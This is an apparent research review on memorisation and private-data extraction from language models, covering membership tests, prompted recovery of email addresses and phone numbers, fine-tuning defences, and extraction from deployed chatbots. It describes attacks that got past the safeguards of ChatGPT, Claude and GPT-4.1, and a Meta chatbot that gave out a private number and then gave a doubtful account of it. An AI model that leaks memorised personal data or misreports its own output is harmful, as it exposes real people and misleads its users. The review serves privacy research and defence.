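$$\frac{\Pr(\text{member}\mid s)}{\Pr(\text{non-member}\mid s)}=\frac{\Pr(s\mid\text{member})}{\Pr(s\mid\text{non-member})}\times\frac{\Pr(\text{member})}{\Pr(\text{non-member})}$$

Suppose 10.1% of training passages and 10.0% of unseen passages have a perplexity between 10 and 12. Finding that a passage falls in that range multiplies the odds that it came from the training data by 1.01, so someone who thought the probability was 50% should raise it to 50.2%.

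Training passages are much more likely than unseen ones to get extreme scores. In the matched comparison on Wikipedia described earlier, about 2.7% of OLMo 2's training passages scored above a threshold that only 0.1% of unseen passages were expected to pass. Passing it multiplies the odds that a passage was in the training data by about 27, which raises a starting probability of 50% to 96%, but a starting probability of 1% to only 21%. Even this threshold is therefore weak evidence about a document picked at random from the internet. Longer passages and lower perplexities can multiply the odds by far more, provided the text is not a licence or a list of numbers.

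### Using membership scores to guide the model

Membership scores can also help recover text that a model has almost memorised. Chen and Shokri (2026), in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, looked at passages where greedy decoding goes wrong at only one or two tokens. During generation, their method compares the model's token probabilities with those of a much smaller model and favours tokens whose probability is unexpectedly high in the larger one, because training on the passage may have raised the right token's probability without making it the first choice.

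The method was tested on the last 10 tokens of 7,000 passages from the Pile. With Pythia 6.9B, greedy decoding reproduced 10.5% of these endings, and nearly 19% more had one or two tokens that were not the model's first choice. Across five sizes of Pythia, the method recovered 4.9–9.1% of the endings with one such token and under 1% of those with two.

The method also lost 12–16% of the endings that greedy decoding gets right, because it steered away from a correct first choice. For Pythia 6.9B, that works out to roughly 14 endings lost and 8 gained per 1,000. Used alone, the method is therefore worse than greedy decoding, though an attacker could run both.

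Chen and Shokri call all the endings that greedy decoding misses "partially memorised", which would be about 90% of the training data. That label is too generous, because models also predict many individual tokens of unseen prose correctly, and Chen and Shokri did not test comparable unseen passages. The recovered endings are better evidence of memorisation, but some of the 10-token ones may be good guesses too. The passages contained no sensitive personal information, so the experiment does not show how well the method would work on private details. The method would also work less well if a service limited how many token probabilities it reveals.

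### Can a membership test ever be proof?

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that no membership test on ordinary text can prove that a commercial model trained on it. Proof requires a known false-positive rate, which here is the chance that the test would give a positive result if the developer had left the document out. Measuring that rate would require retraining the model many times without the document. Outsiders do not know the rest of the training data and could not afford to retrain the model if they did.

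Testing other unseen documents does not show how likely a test is to wrongly flag a particular document. For example, half of all models might assign low perplexity to a document they were not trained on, perhaps because it resembles something in their training data. A test based on low perplexity would wrongly flag that document half the time, even if it never flagged any other unseen document. An author's unpublished drafts are also an imperfect comparison, even though they share the published version's style and subject. Other people quote and discuss the published version, so a model could learn from those quotations and discussions without being trained on the original.

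The matched comparisons described earlier are open to the same objection, because their error rate is an average over similar documents and cannot establish with certainty whether a particular one was in the training data. The objection weakens as the gap grows. Zhang and colleagues themselves accept extraction of a long passage as proof, since a model that had not trained on the text would have a negligible chance of reproducing it.

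They also accept tests that use randomness planted in advance. A news site could add a random nine-digit number to each article before publishing it. Someone could later rank the model's loss on the real number among its losses on all the alternatives, as with a canary. If the model never saw the number, the number's rank is random, however the developer trained the model. Treating a rank in the top 1,000 out of a billion as evidence of training therefore gives a false-positive rate of at most one in a million. *SoK* also recommends planting random sequences to test membership tests.

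The guarantee works only for positive results. A model may well not retain a number that it saw once, so a poor rank does not show that the page was absent from the training data. The author also has to plant the number before anyone collects the page, which few private people will have done.

A real phone number can work almost as well, because much of it is effectively random, but the test cannot show which page the number came from.

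## How much personal information do pretrained models reproduce?

Published estimates of the share of email addresses that a pretrained model reproduces range from about one in five to one in a hundred, even when researchers prompt the model with the exact text that came before each address in its training data. The researchers who reported the lower figure think even that overstates memorisation, because a model could have guessed most of those addresses from the prompt.

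The risk also depends on what an attacker starts with. Someone who has the text leading up to an address probably has the page it came from and can read the address there. Someone who knows only a name has more to gain from asking a model. An attacker with no particular victim can still collect whatever addresses the model produces, as happened with the contact details in GPT-2's samples.

Most of these tests use models that are several years old, because researchers need public training data to check the answers against.

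### Prompting with the text before the detail

The estimate of one in five comes from *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* by Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026). They wrote rules to detect email addresses, IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on a network) and North American phone numbers, and ran them on the whole Pile. They estimate that it contains 12.6 million email addresses, 4.4 million IP addresses and about 300,000 phone numbers, counting repeats.

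Rules for detecting personal information make mistakes, especially with phone numbers. The number 2147483647, a limit that often appears in computer code, looks like a Dallas phone number. The researchers therefore checked a sample by hand and kept the 483 genuine items. They prompted six Pythia models with up to 80 tokens of the text before each item and used greedy decoding. Pythia 6.9B reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly.

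| Pythia model | Email addresses | IP addresses | Phone numbers | Phone numbers with +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 2.3% | 4.7% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 410M | 8.4% | 7.1% | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| 1B | 12.6% | 7.9% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| 1.4B | 16.4% | 11.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| 2.8B | 19.6% | 14.2% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 6.9B | 19.6% | 14.2% | 3.3% | 4.9% |

Larger models reproduced more email and IP addresses, but phone numbers show no clear trend. The 3–5% for phone numbers in the last row is only six of 142, so the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 9%. The researchers spread their sample across five kinds of source, from academic writing to dialogue, so these rates may not hold for the Pile as a whole.

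Pythia 6.9B gave the right area code for 20% of the phone numbers without a country code, but the whole number for only 3%. Subramani and colleagues count the area codes as a privacy risk because they can reveal where someone lives. However, a model can guess an area code if the prompt mentions a city or another local number. It may also be able to guess a complete email address from its owner's name, or copy an IP address from the prompt, since technical text often repeats the same one. The researchers did not test comparable items that the model had never seen, so the rate of memorisation may be lower than the 13.6% rate of correct answers.

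### When the prompt gives the answer away

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tried to measure how much of the answer a prompt contains. (This is a different team from the one that studied diffusion models.) For a prompt p and a correct answer s, their cue score is

$$c(s,p)=\frac{\text{length of the longest unbroken string that } s \text{ and } p \text{ share}}{\text{length of } s}$$

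The comparison ignores capitalisation, spaces and punctuation. For phone numbers, it uses only the digits. For email addresses, the researchers leave out endings such as ".com", score the parts before and after the @ sign separately, and average the two scores, weighted by the length of each part.

These invented examples show how it works:

| Prompt | Correct answer | Cue score |
|---|---|---|
| Contact Anna Kowalska at | anna.kowalska@example.com | 0.68 |
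| Contact Anna Kowalska at | rt7752@example.com | 0.15 |
| Fax 202-555-0142, phone | 202-555-0143 | 0.90 |

In the first row, the prompt contains all 12 letters of "annakowalska", but its longest match with the seven-letter "example" is one letter, so the score is (12 + 1)/19. A model that has never seen this address could still guess it, but would have almost no chance of guessing "rt7752".

Luo and colleagues collected about 49,000 email addresses, and a similar number of phone numbers, from web pages in 32 languages. They prompted three multilingual models with the 100 tokens before each item. The largest, mGPT 13B, reproduced 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. The smallest, with 560 million parameters, reproduced 0.23% and 0.03%.

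Most of the successes had high cue scores. For mGPT 13B, the average was 0.90 for the email addresses it reproduced and 0.50 for the others. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. When Luo and colleagues counted only email addresses with a score below 0.5, the success rate was close to zero. They also found that many of the successful phone number prompts contained a fax number or extension that differed from the answer by only one or two digits.

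A model may have memorised an address that is also easy to guess, so a high cue score does not prove that it guessed. The researchers therefore repeated the test on 16,826 items they had confirmed were absent from the training data. At each cue level, the models succeeded about as often on these as on the training items, which is much stronger evidence of guessing than the cue scores alone.

A few successes are hard to explain as guesses. mGPT 13B reproduced an English phone number with a cue score of 0.20, and the 1.3-billion-parameter version reproduced a Lithuanian one with a score of zero. Low-scoring email addresses are weaker evidence of memorisation, because the score only detects matching characters. If the prompt gives a name in Cyrillic and the address spells it in Latin letters, the score can be near zero even though the address is easy to guess.

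Luo and colleagues also ran eight membership tests on passages containing email addresses, and nearly all had an AUROC between 0.50 (chance) and 0.60. For mGPT 13B, the tests identified only 1.3–1.7% of the training passages at a false-positive rate of 1%. They treat this as further evidence that the privacy risk is small. But near-chance results are typical for pretrained models, and these tests scored whole passages of 50 to 150 tokens rather than the addresses alone.

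### Comparing the two results

| | Subramani and colleagues | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | Pythia 6.9B | mGPT 13B |
| Training data | The Pile, mostly English | Web pages and Wikipedia in 61 languages |
| Items tested | Any email address, IP address or North American phone number | Contact details from pages with an email address, a phone number and an identifiable name |
| Prompt | Up to 80 tokens | 100 tokens |
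| Email addresses reproduced | 19.6% | 1.08% |
| Phone numbers reproduced | 4.2% | 0.23% |
| Comparison with unseen items | None | 16,826 items |

The gap between 19.6% and 1.08% does not show that either study is wrong, because the studies differ in many ways. The mixture of languages is probably not the main reason for the gap, since mGPT 13B reproduced 21 of 2,000 English addresses (1.05%), which is close to its average.

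The rate seems to depend heavily on the choice of text. GPT-J has 6 billion parameters, about as many as Pythia 6.9B, and was also trained on the Pile. When Luo and colleagues tested it on Enron emails, it reproduced 0.95% of the addresses. In another study, described below, it reproduced 15% of the addresses in a set of web pages from the Pile, with 200-token prompts. The rate for a single model can therefore vary about sixteenfold with the text and the prompt. Repetition may explain part of this difference, because an address in a website's footer can appear on thousands of pages.

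The comparison with unseen items favours Luo and colleagues, but it may be flawed. They took their training items from mC4, a public collection of multilingual web pages, and assumed that the models had trained on them. In *mGPT*, Shliazhko, Fenogenova and colleagues (2022) report that, when preparing the data for two of the three models, they removed duplicates, discarded pages that compressed unusually well or badly, and used a classifier to select pages that resembled Wikipedia. Pages full of contact details may not have passed these filters. The models were also trained on only about 400 billion tokens, while web collections can contain up to 6 trillion. If the models never trained on many of the supposed training items, the two groups would have similar success rates even if the models had memorised much of their actual training data.

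To settle the dispute, researchers would need to compare items the model certainly saw in training with items it did not, using prompts that contain the same share of the answer. Suppose that when the prompt contains most of the answer, the model reproduces 20% of the seen addresses and 18% of the unseen ones. When the prompt contains little of the answer, it reproduces 4% of the seen addresses and none of the unseen ones. Memorisation would then explain only 2 of the 20 percentage points in the first case, but all 4 in the second.

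The best version of this test would plant the details at random before training, as Wei and colleagues did with made-up biographies. They also trained matching models without the biographies to measure how often a model gets a detail right by guessing. A model might guess a person's nationality, because the names were chosen to suit the nationalities, but it could not guess the long random identifier in each biography. This design separates memorisation from guessing, but it does not measure how often real people's details appear on the web, which also affects the risk.

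*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) reports that prefix prompts to a fine-tuned diffusion model recovered 1.95% of the email addresses in its fine-tuning data, compared with 0.12% of unseen addresses.

### Starting with only a name

Luo and colleagues also tested whether a model could supply someone's contact details without being given the original text. Some of their prompts gave only a name and asked for an email address or phone number. Others gave the name and one of these details and asked for the other.

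With prompts in each person's own language, mGPT 13B gave the right email address 172 times (0.06% of attempts). Of these, 143 were Gmail addresses, and the part before the @ sign was nearly always the person's name. The model gave the right phone number only 12 times. All 12 were Russian, and their digits were part of the person's email address, which was in the prompt.

If the model had memorised which email address belonged to each person, it should often have produced the address whether prompted with the name or with the original text. It did so for only three addresses, and two of those were Gmail addresses based on the person's name.

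These results suggest that a stranger who knows only someone's name is unlikely to get their contact details from such a model, unless those details are easy to guess. But the researchers tried each prompt only once, using greedy decoding, so repeated sampling might find more.

### Collecting details without a target

An attacker who will accept anyone's email address can do better than one who wants a particular person's. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) prompted GPT-J 5,000 times with a blank email header, which had labels such as "From:", "To:" and "Subject:" but nothing filled in. They used top-k sampling with k = 40 and repeated the experiment three times. On average, GPT-J generated 4,963 different strings that looked like email addresses, and 374 of them were addresses from the Enron emails in its training data.

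The researchers checked GPT-J's output against a list of the 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers that appeared in both the original Enron collection and the Pile's version of it. They counted an output as verified only if it was on the list, and they counted each address once per run, however often the model wrote it. GPT-J may also have produced real addresses from other parts of the Pile, which this method would miss.

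Without this check, the results can be very misleading. When the researchers gave GPT-Neo 1.3B sentences such as "please send an email to", it produced an average of 1,632 different strings that looked like email addresses, but only 27 were on the list. It also produced 939 apparent phone numbers, of which 15 were on the list.

Knowing the original emails gave an attacker little advantage in collecting addresses. GPT-J produced 413 verified addresses when prompted with the first twelve words of real training emails and 374 when prompted with blank headers. The difference was larger for phone numbers, with 180 from the real email text and 76 from blank headers. Larger models also leaked more. With blank headers, Pythia 160M produced 6 verified addresses and Pythia 1.4B produced 263.

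A verified address is not necessarily a memorised one. Many Enron addresses follow the pattern first.last@enron.com, so a model that has learned the pattern can produce real addresses by combining common names. The effect of repetition helps to separate the two explanations. Makhlouf and colleagues pooled the outputs of all seven models they tested and grouped the listed details by how often they occurred in the training data:

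| Occurrences in training | Email addresses recovered | Phone numbers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| 2–3 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 4–5 | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 6–13 | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| 14 to about 50 | 2.5% | 6.4% |
| About 50 or more | 26.9% | 26.3% |

Memorisation is the better explanation for most of the frequently repeated details, because the number of times an exact address occurred should matter much less if the models were only combining common names with a company's address format. But success rates hardly change between one and five occurrences, and some of those successes may be lucky guesses. Even phone numbers can be partly predictable, because a company's numbers often share their first six digits, which leaves only 10,000 possibilities.

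Luo and colleagues tried a similar attack with requests such as "Please list some personal email addresses". Across 32 languages, mGPT 13B produced 140 real email addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers, just under 0.3% of the candidates in each case. They call this negligible, partly because many of the outputs were general contact addresses, such as those beginning with "info@". But 2,074 phone numbers would be a substantial leak if the model had memorised them. They may instead be chance matches, since random digits would match at about the same rate if the training data contained three in every thousand of a country's possible numbers. To tell, the researchers would need to compare this rate with how often the model's numbers match a similar list that it has never seen.

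### Prompts in another language

A developer who tests for leaks only in English might miss some that appear in other languages. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) took English web pages from the Pile that contained 4,695 email addresses, 3,000 phone numbers and 9,005 Twitter handles. They prompted seven models with the 200 tokens before each item, first in English and then translated into French, Italian, Spanish and German.

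The table shows the number of correct answers from three of the models with English and French prompts, with the French total as a percentage of the English one:

| Model | Twitter handles | Email addresses | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 1,020 and 426 (42%) | 726 and 121 (17%) | 495 and 18 (4%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 548 and 492 (90%) | 329 and 195 (59%) | 388 and 111 (29%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 591 and 479 (81%) | 328 and 210 (64%) | 285 and 54 (19%) |

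In Nazare and colleagues' tests with English prompts, phone numbers leaked at the highest rate in five of the seven models. GPT-J reproduced 16.5% of the phone numbers tested, compared with 11.3% of the Twitter handles. Nazare and colleagues describe handles as leaking the most and phone numbers the least. This is true of the totals for most models, but they tested three times as many handles as phone numbers.

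The researchers searched the web for 200 translated passages of each type to check whether the models might have trained on them. They found no exact copies, and the closest page was 47% similar. They conclude that the models link different translations of a passage internally, so a French prompt can retrieve something learned from an English page. Llama and Qwen, which trained on more languages than GPT-J, kept more of their English successes when the prompts were translated.

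The models could produce much the same pattern by guessing. A translation normally leaves people's names unchanged, and a Twitter handle often resembles its owner's name. Translation reduces correct answers least for handles, more for email addresses and most for phone numbers, as one would expect if the models guessed many of the answers from names. A model may also derive a correct phone number from a similar fax number in the prompt. The researchers did not measure these cues or test the models on unseen items. The developers of Llama and Qwen have not disclosed whether they trained on these pages.

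The study's experiment with paraphrases gives better evidence of memorisation. Nazare and colleagues changed the wording and sentence structure of the English prompts but kept their general meaning. The models then produced only about a quarter to a third as many correct handles and email addresses. Paraphrases in other languages reduced the total to about a tenth. If the models had been guessing from the name alone, changing the other words should have had less effect, provided that the paraphrases kept the name and still led naturally to an address.

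GPT-J's output contained a phone number for 1,547 of the French phone prompts but only 233 of the German ones. A low success rate in German may therefore mean that the prompts failed to elicit any number, rather than that the model failed to recall the right one.

### Why a correct guess can still do harm

If a model gives a stranger Anna Kowalska's real email address, the stranger can write to her whether the model memorised the address or guessed it. Makhlouf and colleagues count both cases as leaks for this reason. *Position*, which calls the threat of memorisation overstated, includes inference among the privacy risks it says researchers neglect.

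A model's guess sometimes does little extra harm. For example, anyone who knows a company's email address format can work out an employee's address without a model. Correctly guessing someone's illness from scattered remarks they have made online would be a much more serious intrusion.

A phone number that a model produces may belong to a real person even if the model invented it. The OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025) describes how a man in Britain asked for a train company's contact details and received a private person's phone number. According to Ars Technica's *To avoid admitting ignorance, Meta AI says man’s number is a company*, the chatbot told him it had made up the digits to fit the format of a British mobile number. A chatbot's explanation of its own output is weak evidence, so the number may have come from its training data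 or another source.

Developers need different fixes for memorised and guessed addresses. Removing Anna Kowalska's web page from the training data could stop a model from memorising her address, but the model could still guess it from her name. To prevent that, the developer would have to stop the model from giving out private addresses, including ones it has made up.

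## Do fine-tuned and deployed models reveal private data?

Tests on pretrained models mostly cover text from the public web. Hospitals, banks and software companies also train models on records that were never public, usually by fine-tuning an existing model. Fine-tuning can make private details easier to extract, though how much easier depends on what the model is trained to predict. Most people use language models through chat services, whose safeguards make the model less likely to output memorised text but don't remove it from the model.

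### Why fine-tuning raises the risk

Pretraining often goes through its trillions of tokens about once, while fine-tuning may go through a few thousand records 10 or 25 times, so each record has far more influence on the model. Fine-tuning also comes last, so no long stretch of training on other text follows to weaken what the model memorised. Fine-tuning records tend to be more sensitive than web pages.

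Developers often fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights W and trains two small matrices, B and A, whose product is added to them:

$$W_{\text{new}}=W+BA$$

The rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A. A higher rank gives the model more adjustable numbers in which to store information.

Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 2 on PHEE, a collection of medical texts about harmful drug reactions. Savine gave the model the first half of a text and measured how much of the second half it reproduced. Higher LoRA ranks increased memorisation, but by progressively smaller amounts. Within the attention layers, training the matrices that carry information forward (value and output) caused more memorisation than training those that determine which earlier tokens to use (query and key).

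The fine-tuned model reproduced texts more fully when it assigned them lower perplexity. This follows partly from the definition of perplexity, because the perplexity of a suffix given its prefix determines the chance of generating it. A large drop in perplexity from the original model to the fine-tuned one would be better evidence that fine-tuning caused the memorisation.

### Personal details that appear only in the inputs

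A fine-tuning example usually has an input, such as a patient's letter, and a target, the answer the model should learn to give. A hospital might assume that names are safe if they appear only in the inputs, because the model never has to write them.

Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested whether seven open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters revealed personal details from their fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned the models to classify about 30,000 synthetic financial documents in seven languages, pick out facts about tumours from 2,553 German pathology reports, and write follow-up plans from 26,306 German discharge summaries. The medical records came from real patients at a Munich hospital. The researchers then gave each model the 50 tokens before a personal detail and checked whether it produced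 the detail.

Llama 3.2 1B produced 11.3% of the details in the financial documents after fine-tuning, but it had already produced 10.0% before. This suggests that nearly nine-tenths of the correct answers did not come from memorising the fine-tuning data. The documents are synthetic and contain many stock entries, such as "John Doe", that are easy to guess. Fine-tuning had a clearer effect on some kinds of detail. In a breakdown of one run, correct email addresses rose from 2,176 to 2,695 and correct postal addresses from 577 to 990, while correct company names fell.

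On the discharge summaries, the same model produced one correct name both before and after fine-tuning. Its total for all kinds of personal detail fell from 0.93% to 0.60%, mainly because it stopped producing postcodes. Fine-tuning on private records does not always increase the number of correct details a model gives.

Fine-tuning made the model assign much higher probabilities to the names in the discharge summaries. The model may have memorised these names, or it may only have learned where names occur in German hospital letters and what they look like. To tell which, the researchers would need to compare these probabilities with those for names in similar letters that the model was not trained on.

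In the financial documents, extraction rates were about 3 to 4 percentage points higher for English and Spanish than for German, Italian and Swedish.

A name's frequency in the discharge summaries explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model produced it (R² = 0.237), a much weaker link than repetition has in pretraining. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorised them only when the researchers raised the learning rate about tenfold. Szep and colleagues suspect that a name's context and its usefulness for the task matter more than its frequency. They may also have obscured the relationship by counting any name from the dataset, even when the prompt came from another patient's record.

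### How well did the defences work?

Szep and colleagues compared four defences: differential privacy, an unlearning method that lowers the probability of chosen names after fine-tuning, a similar penalty applied during fine-tuning, and preference training. Preference training shows the model pairs of texts and teaches it to prefer the version with personal details masked.

For the table below, the researchers made the test easier by adding the first letter of each name to the prompt. The figures are for Llama 3.2 1B on the discharge summaries, averaged over three to five training runs except in the first row:

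| Training | Task score | Correct names | Distinct names |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.52 | 25 | 15 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 45.6 | 14.0 |
| Differential privacy | 0.70 | 27.3 | 13.0 |
| Unlearning | 0.70 | 29.0 | 13.8 |
| Preference training | 0.72 | 31.0 | 13.0 |

Szep and colleagues conclude that even the best methods reduce direct memorisation by only about 40%. That seems too pessimistic for this test, because the figure includes the 25 correct names the model produced before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning added about 21, and differential privacy removed all but about two of those. The number of distinct names hardly changed in any condition, so fine-tuning mostly made the model repeat the same few names more often. Results also varied a lot between runs, from 29 to 91 correct names with ordinary fine-tuning.

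The penalty applied during fine-tuning backfired. In the standard test, without the extra letter, the resulting model gave 2,006 correct names, though only 17 were distinct.

The best defence also depended on the size of the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, preference training cut the number of correct names from 48 to 3, while with differential privacy it was 50. The original 8B model produced 83, so preference training seems to have trained the model not to output names in general, including ones it could have guessed. The model may still store names that it no longer outputs.

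### Copying a secret or memorising it

In October 2026, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues published the OpenAI study *Unmasking the Secret Code*, which examined secrets that a model does have to write. This kind of fine-tuning computes the loss only on the target, but the model can read the input while predicting the target. The researchers planted canaries whose targets always contained a random code. In some runs the input also contained the code, and in others the researchers had blacked it out.

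They fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, to sort bank customers' questions by topic. The training set had 10,003 examples, including repeated copies of 64 canaries with four-digit codes. They also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reads images, on computer screenshots containing longer codes. They then hid the code from the input and measured its exposure, its rank among the alternatives in bits:

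| Model | Code visible in training input | Code hidden in training input | Highest possible exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | below 1.2 after 64 appearances | 13.29 by 16 appearances | 13.29 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.39 after 128 appearances | 14.29 by 4 appearances | 14.29 |

These figures are medians. A code that a model has not memorised has a median exposure of about 1 bit, so the models trained with visible codes had learned almost nothing about them. When the code was hidden during training, the typical canary ranked first among all 10,000 four-digit codes, or among 20,000 candidates for longer codes.

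The training step described earlier suggests why. If the code is in the input, the model can copy it, so it already gives the right digits a probability close to 1 and training hardly changes the weights. If the code is hidden, the model can lower its loss only by linking the code to the rest of the record. The researchers confirmed that the models trained with visible codes were copying. When they put a different code in the input, GPT-OSS-20B wrote the new one every time.

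A clinic might fine-tune a model to turn doctors' notes into tidy letters. If a patient's phone number is in both the note and the finished letter, the model can learn to copy it across. If the clinic's software instead adds the number to the letter from a separate database, the model has to memorise it, which is much riskier even though the letters are identical. If the clinic also trained on the input tokens, the model would have to predict the number where it first appears, with nothing to copy from.

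When the input contained the secret code in scrambled or binary form, exposure was generally higher than with a visible code and lower than with a hidden one. Schwarzschild and colleagues warn that low exposure for visible codes does not guarantee privacy in general.

They also found that two canaries with the same number of copies can have very different exposure. With a constant learning rate, GPT-OSS-20B's median exposure for hidden codes that appeared eight times was 3.68 bits when they came early in training and 13.29 bits when they came late. When the learning rate shrank towards the end, as it does in many training runs, the order reversed, with 8.76 bits for early codes and 1.32 bits for late ones.

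A canary's exposure also depended on the other canaries in the training set. Codes that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 bits when every canary appeared four times, but reached the maximum of 13.29 when the training set also contained canaries with more copies. An audit that plants a few canaries can therefore give a falsely reassuring result, or an alarming one, because of choices unrelated to the real records.

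### What researchers have recovered from deployed models

Models that write code can reproduce secrets, such as passwords and access keys, from public code repositories. Ge, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation*, confirmed an average of 92.6 items of private information across five commercial models by searching GitHub and checking the matches by hand. A match shows that the item exists in public code, but does not prove that the model memorised it.

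The largest recoveries of training text from a chat service are from ChatGPT. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues spent $200 on an attack against GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model ChatGPT then used, and extracted over 10,000 distinct training passages. OpenAI does not publish its training data, so they counted a passage only if at least 50 consecutive tokens of it appeared in their 9-terabyte collection of web text. They chose that length by comparing the collection with news articles written after it was made. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe.

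The team then searched 15,000 of the outputs for personal information, including phone numbers, addresses, social media accounts, and names with birthdays. They confirmed that 16.9% of the outputs contained personal information that also appeared in their web collection. Of the outputs that seemed to contain personal information, 85.8% contained real information. One example was someone's email signature with their contact details. Both percentages are shares of outputs rather than people, and the paper describes the people affected only as dozens of individuals.

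*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), an expanded version of this work, raises the count to 27,171 passages. It reports that 9.5% of 15,309 outputs contained a phone number or email address. This figure is lower partly because it covers fewer kinds of information. It is also weaker evidence because it comes from pattern matching alone, which cannot distinguish a real phone number from an invented one.

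The same attack on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro recovered text from only 23 training documents. Another attack made GPT-3.5 produce memorised text in 23.7% of its outputs and GPT-4 in 20.5%. Only three of those outputs from GPT-3.5 and two from GPT-4 contained phone numbers or email addresses. The share of personal information in extracted text therefore depends heavily on the attack, and the 16.9% figure does not apply to other models or methods.

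### Whole books from newer models

The ChatGPT attacks date from 2023 and early 2024, and OpenAI has since blocked the original one. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer services in August and September 2025. Books contain little private information, but the tests show how much text a deployed model can output despite its safeguards.

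The researchers counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, in the right order. These are their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest single passage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 produced the text without any attempt to get past their safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after such attempts, and GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter.

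The table does not rank the models, since the researchers used different settings for each and report a single run. A low figure may mean that a model memorised less or had more effective safeguards. Most of their attempts on other books recovered 10% or less, though they recovered over 94% of each of four books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. As a control, they tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ends, and none of the models could continue even its opening.

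Famous books are among the easiest texts to extract because many copies and quotations circulate online. A private letter that appeared once in the training data would be much harder to recover. Still, in the experiment, safeguards on major services in 2025 did not reliably stop models from outputting long memorised passages. The method still worked on some of the services in December 2025, three months after the researchers warned the companies.

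### How safeguards hide memorised text

Chat services have two main safeguards against revealing private training data. Developers train the model to behave as an assistant and refuse some requests, and they may add a filter, which is separate software that checks the output and blocks certain text. Training the model to refuse changes its weights, but it can make a memorised passage unlikely to appear in a conversation without erasing it. A filter leaves the weights unchanged.

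In 2023, Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted from GPT-3.5 Turbo and prompted the model with all but the last 50 tokens of each. It completed only 3.5% of them correctly, although it had written all of them during the extraction attack. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a closely related model that follows instructions but is not trained for conversation, completed 75% of the same prompts correctly.

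So a standard prefix test on the chat model would have missed over 90% of the passages it had certainly memorised. A developer who tested only the finished product could easily conclude there was little to worry about. Nasr and colleagues recommend also testing the model from before this training.

Hiding text is still useful because a refusal can stop a stranger from getting someone's phone number. But this protection can fail if someone finds a new attack or fine-tunes the model. Removing the text from the model would be a more lasting solution, if it can be done.

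### What outsiders cannot measure

Many of the methods in earlier sections need the probability of each token, which anyone can get from an open model. Ahmed and colleagues could not get token probabilities from the four services they tested. GPT-3.5 Turbo did not provide them in 2023 either, although the Instruct version did.

Without these probabilities, an outsider can only prompt the model and read its output. Finding a phone number that the model produces once in 1,000 attempts can then take thousands of attempts instead of one scoring pass. The outsider also cannot calculate exposure or detect passages that the model has memorised but would almost never produce.

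A chat service also places the user's text inside a conversation, so a tester cannot simply have the model continue a document. Even if the service revealed token probabilities, they would come from a model trained to behave as an assistant. A passage could have high perplexity in a conversation with the chatbot but low perplexity in its base model.

Outside tests can prove that a closed model has memorised a long passage, but failing to extract the passage is very weak evidence that the model hasn't memorised it. Hiding probabilities makes some attacks harder, because both attackers and outside testers use them, but it also means the public mostly has to rely on developers' own measurements.

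### What developers publish

Google has published memorisation tests for its open Gemma models. *Gemma* (2024) uses the standard prefix test with 50-token suffixes and also counts approximate copies that differ by up to 10%. The first Gemma models memorised about as much as Google's earlier models, PaLM and PaLM 2. They memorised some data that Google's tools had classed as potentially personal.

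*Gemma 2* (2024) reports memorisation rates below 0.1% on a uniform sample of the training data. It reports that the memorised data included no highly sensitive personal data, and that 0.00026% of it contained less sensitive personal information. If that percentage refers to passages, it is about one in every 385,000 memorised. With a memorisation rate below 0.1%, Google would have had to test at least 385 million passages to find one, so the percentage may refer to something else.

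The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) shows that Gemma 3 models memorise training data at much lower rates than earlier models. Google scanned the memorised outputs with its Sensitive Data Protection service, which detected no personal information. The service uses broad rules, so it is more likely to flag harmless text than to miss a phone number in a standard format.

These are good results, but the test could miss a lot because it looks for personal information only in outputs that already count as memorised. If the model reproduced someone's phone number correctly but changed too much of the surrounding text, the test would miss it. The amount of memorisation found also depends heavily on the definition, since approximate copies were on average about 24 times as common as exact ones in Gemma 3.

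### How often would an ordinary user see this?

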